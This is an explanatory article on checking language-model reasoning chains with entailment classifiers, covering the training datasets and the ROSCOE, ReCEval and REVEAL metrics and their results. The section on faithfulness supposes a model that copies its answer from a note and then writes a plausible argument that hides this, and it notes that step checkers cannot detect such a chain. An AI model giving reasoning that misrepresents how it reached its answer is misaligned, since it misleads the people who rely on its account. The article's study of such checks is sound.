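# Checking reasoning steps with natural language inference classifiers

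## What an entailment classifier does and what it is asked to check

A language model often writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought, before it answers a question. One way to check a chain is to pass each step to an entailment classifier, a small neural network that takes two texts and estimates whether one follows from the other. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). Researchers first built NLI classifiers to measure language understanding and to check facts, and from 2022 onward several groups applied them to the steps that language models write. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to assess the reasoning.

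Two open questions are how well such a classifier finds a step that does not follow, and whether it can ever show that the written steps did not produce the answer.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A correct answer does not show that the steps behind it are right. *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle in which every game in the Top List either won the critics' acclaim or sold a million units. *Legend of Zelda* is in the Top List, and the critics did not acclaim it, so it must have sold a million units. The example chain reaches the same answer by wrongly concluding that the critics did acclaim the game, then adding a rule, not given in the puzzle, that every acclaimed game sells a million units.

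The two researchers also checked by hand the steps several language models wrote when solving logic puzzles. Meta's LLaMa2-70B answered 80% of 50 puzzles from one set correctly, but only 41% of its 204 steps had a conclusion that followed from the premises. Its chains averaged about four steps, so the ten with wrong answers could hardly have contained all of the roughly 120 invalid steps. On the same puzzles, Mixtral 8x7B answered fewer correctly (58%), but a larger share of its steps were valid (69%).

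Both models are old, but newer models have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on short formal proofs, which a program can check line by line. Models often wrote a proof with a local error, then rejected the same inference when it appeared alone in a prompt. This is encouraging for checking steps one at a time, but it doesn't show that a small classifier could do the job, because the large models were judging their own inferences.

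### The task and its training data

An NLI classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) gives the usual rule for labelling them: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral otherwise. When the pair comes from a reasoning chain, the premise is the material a step relies on and the hypothesis is the step's conclusion. A classifier learns what counts as entailment from pairs that people wrote and labelled, and four collections of such pairs matter most.

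*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The captions serve as the premises and are short, averaging about 14 words. Workers assumed that both sentences in a pair describe the same scene, so "The pets are sitting on a couch" counts as a contradiction of "Two dogs are running through a field", though in strict logic both could be true of different animals.

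MultiNLI, or MNLI, covers a wider range of text. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of written and spoken American English, including government reports, travel guides, fiction and telephone calls. Crowdworkers again wrote the hypotheses, under much the same three instructions, producing 433,000 pairs. Premises average 22 words. The team removed mathematical formulae from them, so training on MNLI alone exposes a classifier to almost no algebra, even though language models write a lot of it.

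FEVER-NLI is adapted from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) asked trained annotators to write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter those claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. Annotators then marked each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. These labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. The NLI version uses the evidence as the premise. That evidence comes from the retrieval system in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018), which selects up to five Wikipedia sentences per claim.

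The fourth collection, ANLI, is adversarial. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowdworkers to write hypotheses that a current classifier would get wrong, and had other people confirm the labels. They ran three rounds, each against a stronger classifier. ANLI has 162,865 training pairs. Its premises are passages of several sentences (250 to 600 characters in the first round), and its labels are worded as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A RoBERTa classifier trained on all four collections scored 92.6% on SNLI, 91.0% on MNLI and 53.7% on ANLI, where guessing would score 33%. The ANLI score is lower partly because the test set holds only pairs that a classifier had got wrong. Still, these passages are the closest the training data comes to a reasoning step with several premises. A more recent classifier does not do much better. Mashiach, in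 *DeBERTa Large fine tuned on ANLI*, reports 61.8% on the test pairs, against 98.6% on the training pairs.

### From two texts to three probabilities

Most of these checkers use RoBERTa or DeBERTa, two networks descended from BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues developed at Google (*BERT*, 2018). RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture, but Liu, Ott and colleagues trained it for longer and on ten times as much text, and dropped one of BERT's two training exercises (*RoBERTa*, 2019). DeBERTa changes the architecture by representing each word with two vectors, one for its content and one for its position (*DeBERTa*, 2020).

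The route from text to verdict is much the same in all three. Software joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. In each layer of the network, the vector for every token takes in information from all the other tokens, to its left and to its right. A word in the hypothesis can thus draw on any word in the premise, which would be impossible if the network encoded the two texts apart. After the last layer, the vector C at the front marker stands for the whole pair. Fine-tuning for NLI adds one small matrix W, with a row for each label, and the product CWᵀ gives three numbers, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into probabilities:

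pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose the premise is "All metals conduct electricity. Copper is a metal." and the hypothesis is "Copper conducts electricity." Suppose also that the classifier's logits are 3.2 for entailment, 0.4 for neutral and -1.5 for contradiction. Their exponentials are about 24.53, 1.49 and 0.22. Dividing each by their sum, 26.25, gives probabilities of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. Classifiers of this type do the whole calculation in a single pass through the network, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, whereas an LLM judge that explains itself needs a pass for every token it writes.

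The order of the labels and the length of the input can each make the result wrong without any warning. Mashiach's classifier outputs entailment, neutral, contradiction, but Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large* outputs contradiction, entailment, neutral, and anyone who mixed up the two would record the copper step as a contradiction with probability 0.93. BERT and RoBERTa train on sequences of at most 512 tokens, and Mashiach's classifier on 128. Laurer's sample code for a popular DeBERTa classifier, in *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, cuts off whatever does not fit, so a long list of premises may lose the one that the conclusion depends on.

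### What a reader would infer, and what follows

In NLI, an entailment is a conclusion "that a person would typically infer" from the premise, according to *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023). The task was never meant to measure logical consequence, and a pair from the NLI researcher Bill MacCartney, reproduced in lecture slides from Saarland University, shows the difference. The premise is "Several airlines polled saw costs grow more than expected, even after adjusting for inflation", and the hypothesis is "Some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases". This pair counts as entailment in NLI but not in logic, because the premise says that the airlines' costs grew but not whether they reported it, as *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) points out.

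The looseness is deliberate, because the designers of these datasets wanted judgments that come naturally to untrained people. *Distributed NLI* (2021) describes how people disagree as a result. In one item from *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), the premise is that most pundits side with a man, and the hypothesis is that he has a large following among them. One annotator chose entailment, and another chose neutral, reasoning that a majority need not be a large number.

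If the copper example loses its general rule and keeps only the premise "Copper is a metal", the step is invalid. But workers on SNLI and MNLI were told to use what they knew about the world, and a worker who did so could fairly label the step an entailment. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined 3,200 ANLI pairs and found that 58% to 64% of them, depending on the round, require reasoning or facts from outside the pair; entailments of this kind make up 15% to 19% of all pairs. FEVER's annotators, by contrast, were told not to use their own knowledge, so "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. A classifier trained on all four collections has learned from both policies, and it may well pass a step whose missing premise is common knowledge.

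*Entailed Between the Lines* finds that most NLI benchmarks contain disproportionately many explicit entailments, which follow from synonyms, paraphrase or grammar. It distinguishes these from implied entailments, which take an additional step such as logical reasoning or world knowledge. Reasoning steps mostly involve implied entailments. Classifiers can also learn shortcuts that sometimes let them predict the label without the premise.

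Formal logic is not necessarily the right standard for judging NLI, though. In classical logic, any statement follows from two premises that contradict each other. Readers would not accept such a step, and Sadeddine and Suchanek deliberately kept that rule out of their logic-based checker.

### Valid, grounded, sound, faithful

Research in this field often uses four terms for what can be right or wrong with a reasoning chain. Suppose the context reads: "All metals conduct electricity. Copper is a metal. Magnets attract anything magnetic."

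A step is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its stated premises, whether or not those premises are true. "All metals conduct electricity, and salt water conducts electricity, so salt water is a metal" is invalid because the conclusion does not follow from the premises, even though both are true.

A step is *grounded* if every premise comes from the context or from an earlier conclusion. "All metals are magnetic, copper is a metal, so copper is magnetic" is valid but not grounded, because the model added the premise that all metals are magnetic, which isn't in the context.

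Sadeddine and Suchanek call a step *sound* if it is both valid and grounded. By this definition, a step that builds on a mistake can still be sound. If the chain goes on "Copper is magnetic, magnets attract anything magnetic, so magnets attract copper", the new step is valid, and it is grounded because an earlier conclusion supplies its first premise. Their definition catches the problem only in the chain as a whole, which is sound if all its steps are. From here on, *sound* has a stricter sense, which also requires that a step not rest on an earlier error.

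A chain as a whole is *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually produced the model's answer. Suppose a model is asked whether copper conducts electricity, and a stray note in the prompt gives the answer as yes. The model copies the answer from the note and then writes the two-premise argument about metals. Every step is sound, but the chain is not faithful. A classifier cannot detect this, because it would receive the same text, and return the same probabilities, if the model had reasoned its way from metals to copper. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses "unfaithful" in a different sense, for an explanation that does not entail the answer, which is a matter of validity.

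### Macro-F1 and Somers' D

Accuracy alone overstates how good a checker is when bad steps are rare. If 90 of 100 steps are valid, a checker that passes every step is 90% accurate but useless, because it catches none of the 10 bad steps.

Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision P is the share of the steps the checker assigned to the class that belong there, recall R is the share of the steps in the class that the checker assigned to it, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores. The lazy checker has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 on valid steps, for an F1 of 0.95. It identifies no invalid steps, so its F1 on that class is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.47. Sanyal and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the labels in their test sets were unbalanced.

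Macro-F1 requires verdicts, but Somers' D can be computed directly from scores. Researchers use it to test whether a score ranks good chains above bad ones. They pair each chain that has no errors with each chain that has an error, count the pairs in which the clean chain scores higher, subtract the pairs in which it scores lower, and divide by the total number of pairs. For example, three clean chains with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two flawed chains with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 make six pairs. The clean chain scores higher in five pairs and lower in one, so D is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. D is 1 if every clean chain scores above every flawed one, about 0 if the scores are unrelated to errors, and -1 if every flawed chain scores above every clean one. A high D does not show which score should separate pass from fail.

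### What the builder of a checker has to decide

An entailment classifier scores a pair of texts. To use it to judge a chain of reasoning steps, the user has to make five choices, and systems that share a classifier can differ on all of them.

The user must first decide what counts as a step. It might be a sentence, or a conclusion together with the premises it cites. Models differ in how many premises they use per step. On the made-up puzzles that Sadeddine and Suchanek used, Mixtral averaged 3.75 premises per step, and the newer LLaMa3-80B averaged about two.

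The checker must also choose which text to give the classifier as premises. To check validity, Sadeddine and Suchanek used the step's own premises. To check groundedness, they tried comparing each premise either with single sentences from the context and earlier conclusions or with all of that material at once. Too little text can make a good step look neutral, while too much may exceed the length limit or let the conclusion follow from something the step never mentioned.

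The choice of which label to score affects whether a checker catches unsupported steps. Suppose a step draws an unsupported conclusion and the classifier gives it 0.08 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. A checker that requires entailment rejects the step, while one that tests only for contradiction accepts it. Sanyal and colleagues merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not support", which amounts to requiring entailment.

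A checker also has to combine the step scores into a score for the chain. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.86, the minimum is 0.05 and the product is about 0.03. The mean stays high even though one bad step is enough to invalidate a deduction. The product shrinks as the chain gets longer, even if every step scores well, so twenty steps at 0.95 each get only 0.36.

Finally, the threshold is the score at which a step passes. Sanyal and colleagues typically set it at 0.5 for the language models they tested. With three labels, this is stricter than passing every step whose most probable label is entailment. For example, a step with 0.45 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.20 for contradiction fails even though entailment is its top label.

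## ROSCOE and ReCEval: scoring a chain by contradiction or by entailment

ROSCOE (2022) and ReCEval (2023) are sets of scores for reasoning chains that don't need a correct chain for comparison. Both run one of Laurer's ready-made NLI classifiers over the steps. The main difference is that ROSCOE's logic scores fall only when the classifier detects a contradiction, while ReCEval also requires the premises within a step to entail its conclusion. A step that is merely unsupported should therefore pass ROSCOE's check but fail ReCEval's.

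### ROSCOE's two contradiction scores

In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed 18 scores, each from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Most measure how similar the steps are to the problem text or to each other, and a few measure grammar and fluency. The scores named "faithfulness" measure how closely the steps match the source text, not whether the chain reflects the process that produced the answer. Only two of the 18 use an NLI classifier.

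Call the steps of the chain h₁ to h_N and the sentences of the problem s₁ to s_T, and let p_contr be the probability that the classifier gives to contradiction for a pair of texts. The two scores are:

Self-Consistency = 1 − max p_contr(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs of steps with j < i

Source-Consistency = 1 − max p_contr(hᵢ, sⱼ), over all steps i and all source sentences j

Suppose a chain has two steps and the problem has two sentences. The four step-and-source pairs have contradiction probabilities of, say, 0.02, 0.05, 0.91 and 0.03. Source-Consistency is 1 minus the highest of these, or 0.09. If the classifier gives 0.04 for the single pair of steps, Self-Consistency is 0.96. Taking the maximum treats one contradiction as enough for the whole argument to fail.

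Neither formula includes the entailment probability, so they don't penalize a neutral step. Take the context "All metals conduct electricity. Copper is a metal." and the step "So copper is expensive." The context neither supports nor contradicts the step. A classifier might assign contradiction probabilities of 0.02 for one sentence and 0.03 for the other, which gives a score of 0.97. The valid conclusion "So copper conducts electricity" would score about the same, and so would a series of true but irrelevant statements about copper.

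Comparing sentences one pair at a time can also miss real contradictions. If Ann has three apples and Bob has four, the step "Together they have eight" conflicts with the two facts combined, but not with either one alone. Arithmetic errors are often like this.

A good chain, by contrast, is more likely to get a bad score the longer it is, because one pair of steps wrongly flagged as a contradiction is enough. A chain of N steps contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so three steps make 3 pairs and twenty steps make 190.

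### Altered chains and judged chains

Researchers need chains with known errors to test such scores. Golovneva's team read chains written by GPT-3 and other models and sorted the mistakes into nine types. Three concern the content of the problem. A step may misstate something in it (factuality), bring in irrelevant or wrong information (hallucination), or get everyday knowledge wrong (commonsense). The other six are redundant information, repetition, missing steps, arithmetic errors, bad grammar, and steps that contradict each other or don't form a coherent argument (coherency). A contradiction score is clearly relevant to factuality and coherency, but much less so to the rest.

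Golovneva and colleagues then assembled two kinds of test data. For the first, they took correct chains from six datasets and damaged half of them with simple rules, such as negating a step, inserting a step from another problem or shuffling the numbers. For the second, they collected chains that language models had written for 965 problems from five other datasets, and five expert annotators marked the errors, taking about two and a half minutes per chain. The team had first tried anonymous crowdworkers, but struggled to get accurate labels from them even when paying more than $30 an hour.

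EntailmentBank, one of the six datasets, is also the main dataset used to test ReCEval. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, built it from 1,840 grade-school science questions. Three trained students explained each correct answer as a tree, with known facts at the bottom, intermediate conclusions above them and the answer at the top. A typical step joins two facts. For example, if species with similar characteristics may share a common ancestor, and rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics, then rhinoceroses and horses might share a common ancestor. A different author reviewed every step. Each tree took about 20 minutes to create. The trees contain 5,881 steps, an average of 3.2 per tree, though half of the trees have only one or two steps.

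These steps suit an NLI classifier unusually well. Dalvi and colleagues told the students to make one inference per step and to include all the knowledge a young child would need. They also used the NLI standard for a good step, which is what a person would typically infer. Language models, by contrast, often leave out a premise that seems obvious.

### What the contradiction scores catch

On altered EntailmentBank chains, both scores detect a negated step well, with a Somers' D of 0.86 for Source-Consistency and 0.78 for Self-Consistency. Without ties, a D of 0.86 means that the clean chain scores higher in 93% of pairs. For a step inserted from another problem, D is only 0.29 for Source-Consistency and 0.40 for Self-Consistency, as one would expect when the inserted step is usually neutral.

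The results for negation depend heavily on the kind of text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same alteration gives a D of 0.22 for Source-Consistency and 0.12 for Self-Consistency. NLI training data contains little algebra, which probably explains much of the drop. But D is also low, at 0.29 and 0.04, on ProofWriter, whose puzzles use only short English sentences such as "The cow is not big." One puzzle that Golovneva and colleagues print has 20 facts and rules and a nine-step solution. That makes 180 step-and-source pairs, many about the same few animals, so false alarms are likely.

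Deleting a step can even improve a chain's score. On EQASC, a set of short explanations, Self-Consistency has a D of −0.71 for chains with a step removed, so the damaged chains usually score higher than the intact ones. This happens because the printed examples have two steps, and removing one leaves no pair of steps that could contradict each other.

Missing steps were also the most common error in all five sets of model-written chains, affecting 109 of the 210 chains on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. The contradiction scores detect them poorly at best. Source-Consistency has a D of 0.18 for missing steps on DROP, and Self-Consistency has a D of 0.22 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On the other three sets, neither score has a significant positive correlation, and on two of them Self-Consistency has a significant negative correlation.

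Logic errors matter most here. The annotators marked one wherever a conclusion contradicted an earlier statement or lacked enough support, and a contradiction score can detect only the first kind.

| Chains | With a logic error | Source-Consistency | Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 57 of 200 | 0.08 | 0.22* |
| CosmosQA (everyday stories) | 48 of 195 | 0.11 | 0.19* |
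| DROP (reading and counting) | 20 of 210 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 17 of 151 | 0.11 | 0.53* |
| SemEval (everyday stories) | 17 of 209 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

The figures are Somers' D, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. Only the e-SNLI figure is high. Its problems come from SNLI, the collection of photo captions, which may be the kind of text that NLI classifiers handle best. But that figure is based on just 17 flawed chains.

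Individual cases raise doubts about even the better figures. In one e-SNLI problem, the premise is that people are standing in line for beer and curry, and the claim is that people are standing in line. The model denied the claim, saying the people were "not just standing in line". Annotators marked this as contradicting the problem, but its Source-Consistency score was 0.976.

In another example, two women are embracing while holding takeaway packages, and the claim is that men are fighting outside a deli. The model wrote that the women must be friends or family, that they are not fighting, and that the answer is no. Annotators marked a logic error, presumably because people who embrace need not be friends or family. The Self-Consistency score was only 0.079, which counts as a success in the correlation because the annotators also found an error. But no two of the model's statements contradict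 each other, so the classifier seems to have given a flawed chain a low score for the wrong reason.

Golovneva and colleagues also warn against reusing a threshold from one dataset on another. Their scores separate damaged chains from clean ones fairly well within a dataset, but the whole range of scores shifts between datasets. With one of their similarity scores, a cutoff of about 0.95 for spotting repeated steps in EntailmentBank would flag nearly every clean chain in EQASC.

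### How ReCEval splits and scores a step

*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treats a chain as an informal proof. Each step should follow from what came before it (correctness) and bring the reader closer to the answer (informativeness). It uses NLI classifiers only to measure correctness.

ReCEval first finds the premises and the conclusion within each step. A sentence such as "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the moon to orbit the earth" contains both. A semantic role labeller, a program that finds each verb in a sentence and identifies who did what to whom, breaks the sentence into overlapping fragments. ReCEval keeps a set of fragments that don't overlap and calls them reasoning content units. Simple rules then label each unit as a premise or a conclusion. The last unit is usually the conclusion, but a unit that directly follows "because" or "since" is a premise, so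 the conclusion comes first in "Allen's age is 99 since the fraction is 11/18".

For each step, ReCEval joins the premise units p₁ to p_t into one text and asks for the probability that they entail the conclusion c:

within-step score = P_entail(p₁ … p_t ; c)

ReCEval is designed to give a neutral conclusion a low score, because the conclusion may be a hallucination. In the earlier example, "Copper is a metal, so copper is expensive" might get 0.05 from ReCEval, although it would get 0.97 from ROSCOE.

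A separate check compares the conclusion with each sentence r of the problem and with each earlier conclusion:

cross-step score = 1 − max P_contr(r ; c), over all r

ReCEval treats a chain as only as good as its worst step, so each of the chain's scores is the minimum over its steps. For the cross-step score, this minimum equals 1 minus the largest contradiction probability in the chain. The cross-step score therefore amounts to ROSCOE's two formulas merged into one, except that ReCEval compares conclusions instead of whole steps.

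Prasad's team worried that strict entailment would be unfair to informal reasoning, which often leaves premises out. They therefore added a looser score that doesn't use NLI. It compares how probable a language model finds the conclusion with and without the premises:

information score = log g(c | premises) − log g′(c)

g and g′ are versions of T5, a text-generating model, fine-tuned to write conclusions, one with the premises and one without. A positive score means that the premises make the conclusion easier to predict. The fine-tuning requires correct chains, whereas the NLI classifier can be used without further training.

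### The moon and the planets

Prasad and colleagues illustrate the errors they mean with the question of what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. The context gives four facts: gravity causes orbits, moons orbit planets, Earth is a planet, and the Moon is a moon. A language model correctly answered "Earth's gravity", but both steps it wrote are faulty.

The first step concludes that "the moon and earth are planets" from the premises that the Moon is a moon and that Earth is a planet. The premises don't entail this, so the within-step score should be low. The step is also useless for answering the question.

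The second step reads "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth." It assumes that the Moon orbits Earth. The context implies this, because moons orbit planets, but the model never derived it. A contradiction check doesn't catch the omission because the step contradicts nothing.

The within-step score would probably miss the gap, judging by the team's figures for a correct chain on the same question. That chain first concludes that the Moon orbits Earth, and its second step is almost word for word the same as the model's. The chain's correctness score is 0.91. Since a chain's score is the minimum over its steps, the second step must have scored at least 0.91. The faulty chain fails only on its first step, because the within-step score depends only on the text inside a step and would be about the same for the model's second step, even though no earlier step establishes its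 missing premise.

A chain about classifying galaxies gets a similarly lenient score of 0.84, even though it moves from shape being a property of an object's appearance to shape being usable for classifying objects, and leaves the definition of classifying in a separate sentence. One would expect this from a classifier that learned from people who used their knowledge of the world.

Clear errors do lower the score. When the team changed the first conclusion of the correct moon chain to say that the Moon does *not* orbit Earth, its score fell from 0.91 to 0.25.

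### Results on altered EntailmentBank chains

ROSCOE's way of damaging EntailmentBank chains left a shortcut for detecting the errors. Many steps in these chains repeat a fact from the problem word for word. If such a fact is negated or replaced, a program can detect the mismatch with the problem without judging any inference. Prasad and colleagues therefore altered only the intermediate conclusions, which do not appear in the problem. For hallucinations, they replaced a conclusion with one of the irrelevant science sentences that Dalvi and colleagues supplied as distractors. For swaps, they exchanged a conclusion with one of the premises behind it.

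The change made the test much harder. For negation, one group of ROSCOE's similarity scores fell from a D of 0.92 on the original alterations to 0.40 on the new ones. The contradiction scores fell less, from 0.91 to 0.82, because they respond to the negation itself.

The published comparison on the new chains credits ReCEval with 0.89 for hallucinations, 0.88 for negations and 0.39 for swaps, against 0.20, 0.82 and 0.16 for ROSCOE's contradiction scores. But no single ReCEval score achieves all three figures. For each type of error, the team reported the best of three correctness scores:

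| Score | Hallucination | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, contradiction | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| ReCEval, entailment within the step | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| ReCEval, contradiction across steps | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| ReCEval, information score | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

The 0.89 for hallucinations comes from the fine-tuned T5 models, not the NLI classifier, and the same T5 score is nearly useless for detecting negation. "The moon does not orbit the earth" shares almost all its words with the correct conclusion, so the premises make both easy to predict. Someone who uses ReCEval on new chains can't pick the best score for each because they don't know in advance which kind of error to expect. Of the three scores, entailment within the step performs most evenly across error types, and it is only a little worse than the best score except on hallucinations.

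A less prominent experiment compares the two labels directly. On EntailmentBank's development chains, the team gave the classifier the same premises and conclusion from each step and scored them once by entailment and once by the absence of contradiction. For hallucinations, D was 0.71 with entailment and 0.02 with absence of contradiction. For swaps it was 0.37 against 0.08, and for negations 0.84 against 0.82. A contradiction check therefore misses unsupported conclusions, though both methods detect negated ones. This is the best evidence in either paper that requiring entailment matters, because nothing else differs between the two conditions.

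Swaps remain hard to detect with any of the scores. A D of 0.38 means that the clean chain scores higher in only about 69% of pairs. After a swap, each sentence may still be true and on topic, with only the direction of the inference wrong. The classifier is worst at detecting this purely logical error.

### Better premises help more than more premises

How much of the remaining error is the classifier's fault, and how much comes from giving it the wrong text? EntailmentBank offers a way to find out, since its trees record which facts support which conclusion. Prasad and colleagues used the trees to build ideal units and fed them to the same classifier:

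| Units for the entailment score | Hallucination | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found automatically | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Taken from the trees | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

With ideal units, the plain entailment score matches the best fine-tuned T5 result on hallucinations. Better sentence splitting explains only part of the gain, because the ideal units also include every premise behind a conclusion, even one the chain states in another sentence, and exclude everything irrelevant. In the correct chain, for instance, they would supply the premise that the Moon orbits Earth. However, constructing ideal units requires a tree, which is unavailable outside a dataset like this one.

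One substitute is to add the preceding steps to the premises, but this makes the results worse. With one preceding step, D falls from 0.71 to 0.52 for hallucinations and from 0.84 to 0.66 for negations. With two, it recovers only slightly, to 0.56 and 0.73. The extra sentences probably interfere with the classification more often than they supply a missing premise.

More context does help the contradiction check. D for negations rises from 0.79 when each conclusion is compared with only one preceding step to 0.90 when it is compared with everything earlier. This makes sense because the negated statement may conflict with a fact from any part of the problem. Whether the classifier gets the earlier sentences one by one or joined into a single text makes little difference. D is 0.90 for negations and 0.16 for swaps when the sentences are given one by one, and 0.89 and 0.22 when they are joined.

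The size of a step also matters. For swaps, D is 0.38 when each sentence is a step, 0.28 when each unit is a step, and 0.13 when the whole chain is one step. A single unit usually has no premises beside it, and a whole chain contains so much material that only the final conclusion is effectively checked.

Taking the minimum makes a correct chain more likely to get a low score the longer it is, though the effect is small in these short chains. If a classifier wrongly gives a low score to one valid step in twenty, independently of the others, a correct chain of three steps has a 14% chance of getting a low score, and a correct chain of twenty steps has a 64% chance. Later work on ARES, a checker designed for errors that carry over from one step to the next, tests such rules on longer chains.

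### Results on chains that models wrote

On real errors, most of the advantage disappears. For logic errors in the GSM8K chains, ReCEval's best D is 0.25, again from the T5 score. Entailment within the step gets 0.23, and ROSCOE's contradiction score gets 0.22. Without ties, a D of 0.23 means that a chain without a logic error outscores one with a logic error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

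For DROP, Prasad and colleagues report a D of 0.16 for ReCEval and 0.01 for ROSCOE. This comparison is unfair to ROSCOE. They say they report the best variant of each metric, but their DROP figures for ROSCOE's contradiction scores match Source-Consistency alone. In the original ROSCOE results, Self-Consistency had a D of 0.19 on the same errors, slightly higher than ReCEval's. But the 0.19 was not statistically significant, and 20 flawed chains are too few to show which metric is better.

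ReCEval looks better on some broader measures. Its entailment score has a D of 0.36 with the annotators' ratings of overall quality on GSM8K, compared with 0.28 for ROSCOE's contradiction score.

Requiring entailment helps a lot on altered chains but little on real ones, partly because the altered chains are artificial. Each contains exactly one error, which the researchers inserted into an otherwise careful explanation. A replaced conclusion has little to do with its premises, whereas a language model's mistake usually sounds as if it could follow from them. Model-written chains also leave out premises and include arithmetic, so strict entailment gives low scores to good steps as well as bad ones, making them hard to tell apart. Fewer than 20% of the DROP chains have more than one step.

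Some of the drop comes from the test rather than the scores. A model-written chain can contain several errors at once. A good checker should give a low score to a chain that has sound logic but misstates a fact from the problem, but a test of logic alone counts that low score as a mistake.

The results for rarer errors are not very reliable, because the GSM8K set contains only eight chains with hallucinations, seven with arithmetic errors and two with repetition. ROSCOE's Self-Consistency has a D of 0.98 for repetition there, which depends entirely on those two chains. Picking the best of several scores for each error type makes the results even less reliable, because with so few cases a score may rank highest by luck.

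Prasad's team also tried an LLM judge, asking GPT-3.5-turbo to rate entailment from 0 to 1 on 50 EntailmentBank chains. It scored 0.86 for hallucinations, 0.91 for negations and 0.38 for swaps. These scores look equal to ReCEval's best published figures, and the hallucination score looks clearly better than the classifier's 0.71, although the samples differ. GPT-3.5-turbo is weak by current standards, so the comparison gives no reason to think that a small classifier is more accurate. Other researchers have since tested DeBERTa against LLM judges on single deductive steps.

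### Choosing among sampled answers

A score that ranks chains only slightly better than chance can still be useful if there are many chains to choose from. Prasad and colleagues had FLAN T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, write 20 chains for each problem in the GSM8K test set and kept the answer from the top-ranked chain.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One chain, most probable word each time | 17.3% |
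| Best of 20 by ROSCOE's contradiction scores | 19.0% |
| Best of 20 by ReCEval's informativeness | 18.7% |
| Best of 20 by ReCEval's correctness | 19.6% |
| Best of 20 by both ReCEval properties | 20.5% |

ReCEval's correctness scores thus add 2.3 percentage points, and ROSCOE's contradiction scores add 1.7. The second figure is cleaner evidence for NLI, since the correctness scores include the one from T5. Both gains are small given that they require sampling 20 times as many chains. The experiment also omits the most natural baseline, taking the answer that most of the 20 chains agree on. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether checking the steps is better than a method that needs no classifier.

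## REVEAL: checking facts against evidence and checking logic between steps

A step in a reasoning chain can fail because it states something false or because it doesn't follow from the steps before it. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a benchmark with separate human labels for the two problems. The entailment classifier tested in the paper was better than every prompted language model at judging whether a Wikipedia passage supports a step, but worse than all of them at judging whether a step follows from earlier ones.

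### Separate labels for facts and logic

Three language models (GPT-3, Flan-PaLM-540B and Flan-UL2-20B) wrote the chains to answer questions from four existing datasets. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that depend on unstated knowledge, such as whether a black widow would have use for peaches. MuSiQue questions require combining two facts. In Sports Understanding, the model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and in Fermi, it estimates quantities such as the volume of blood in a newborn baby. Each sentence of a chain counts as one step.

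Thirteen annotators labelled the steps, and each step received five annotations. Jacovi and colleagues split the work into two tasks because they thought that reading a passage closely and thinking critically about an argument interfere with each other. In the first task, annotators read a whole chain and marked whether each step was relevant, whether it introduced new facts (an attribution step), drew an inference (a logic step) or did both, and whether any inference was correct. In the second, they compared each attribution step with up to three Wikipedia passages and decided whether each passage fully supported it, partially supported it, contradicted it or did not support it. Each step took five to ten minutes to annotate.

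The main part of the benchmark has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps. About 1,980 of these are attribution steps and 1,390 are logic steps.

REVEAL gives an example of a logically correct step that rests on a false premise. Asked whether California or Texas has the bigger population, a chain states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million. It concludes that Texas has the bigger population and answers "Texas". The figure for Texas is wrong, which the attribution task is meant to catch. But the conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the two figures as stated.

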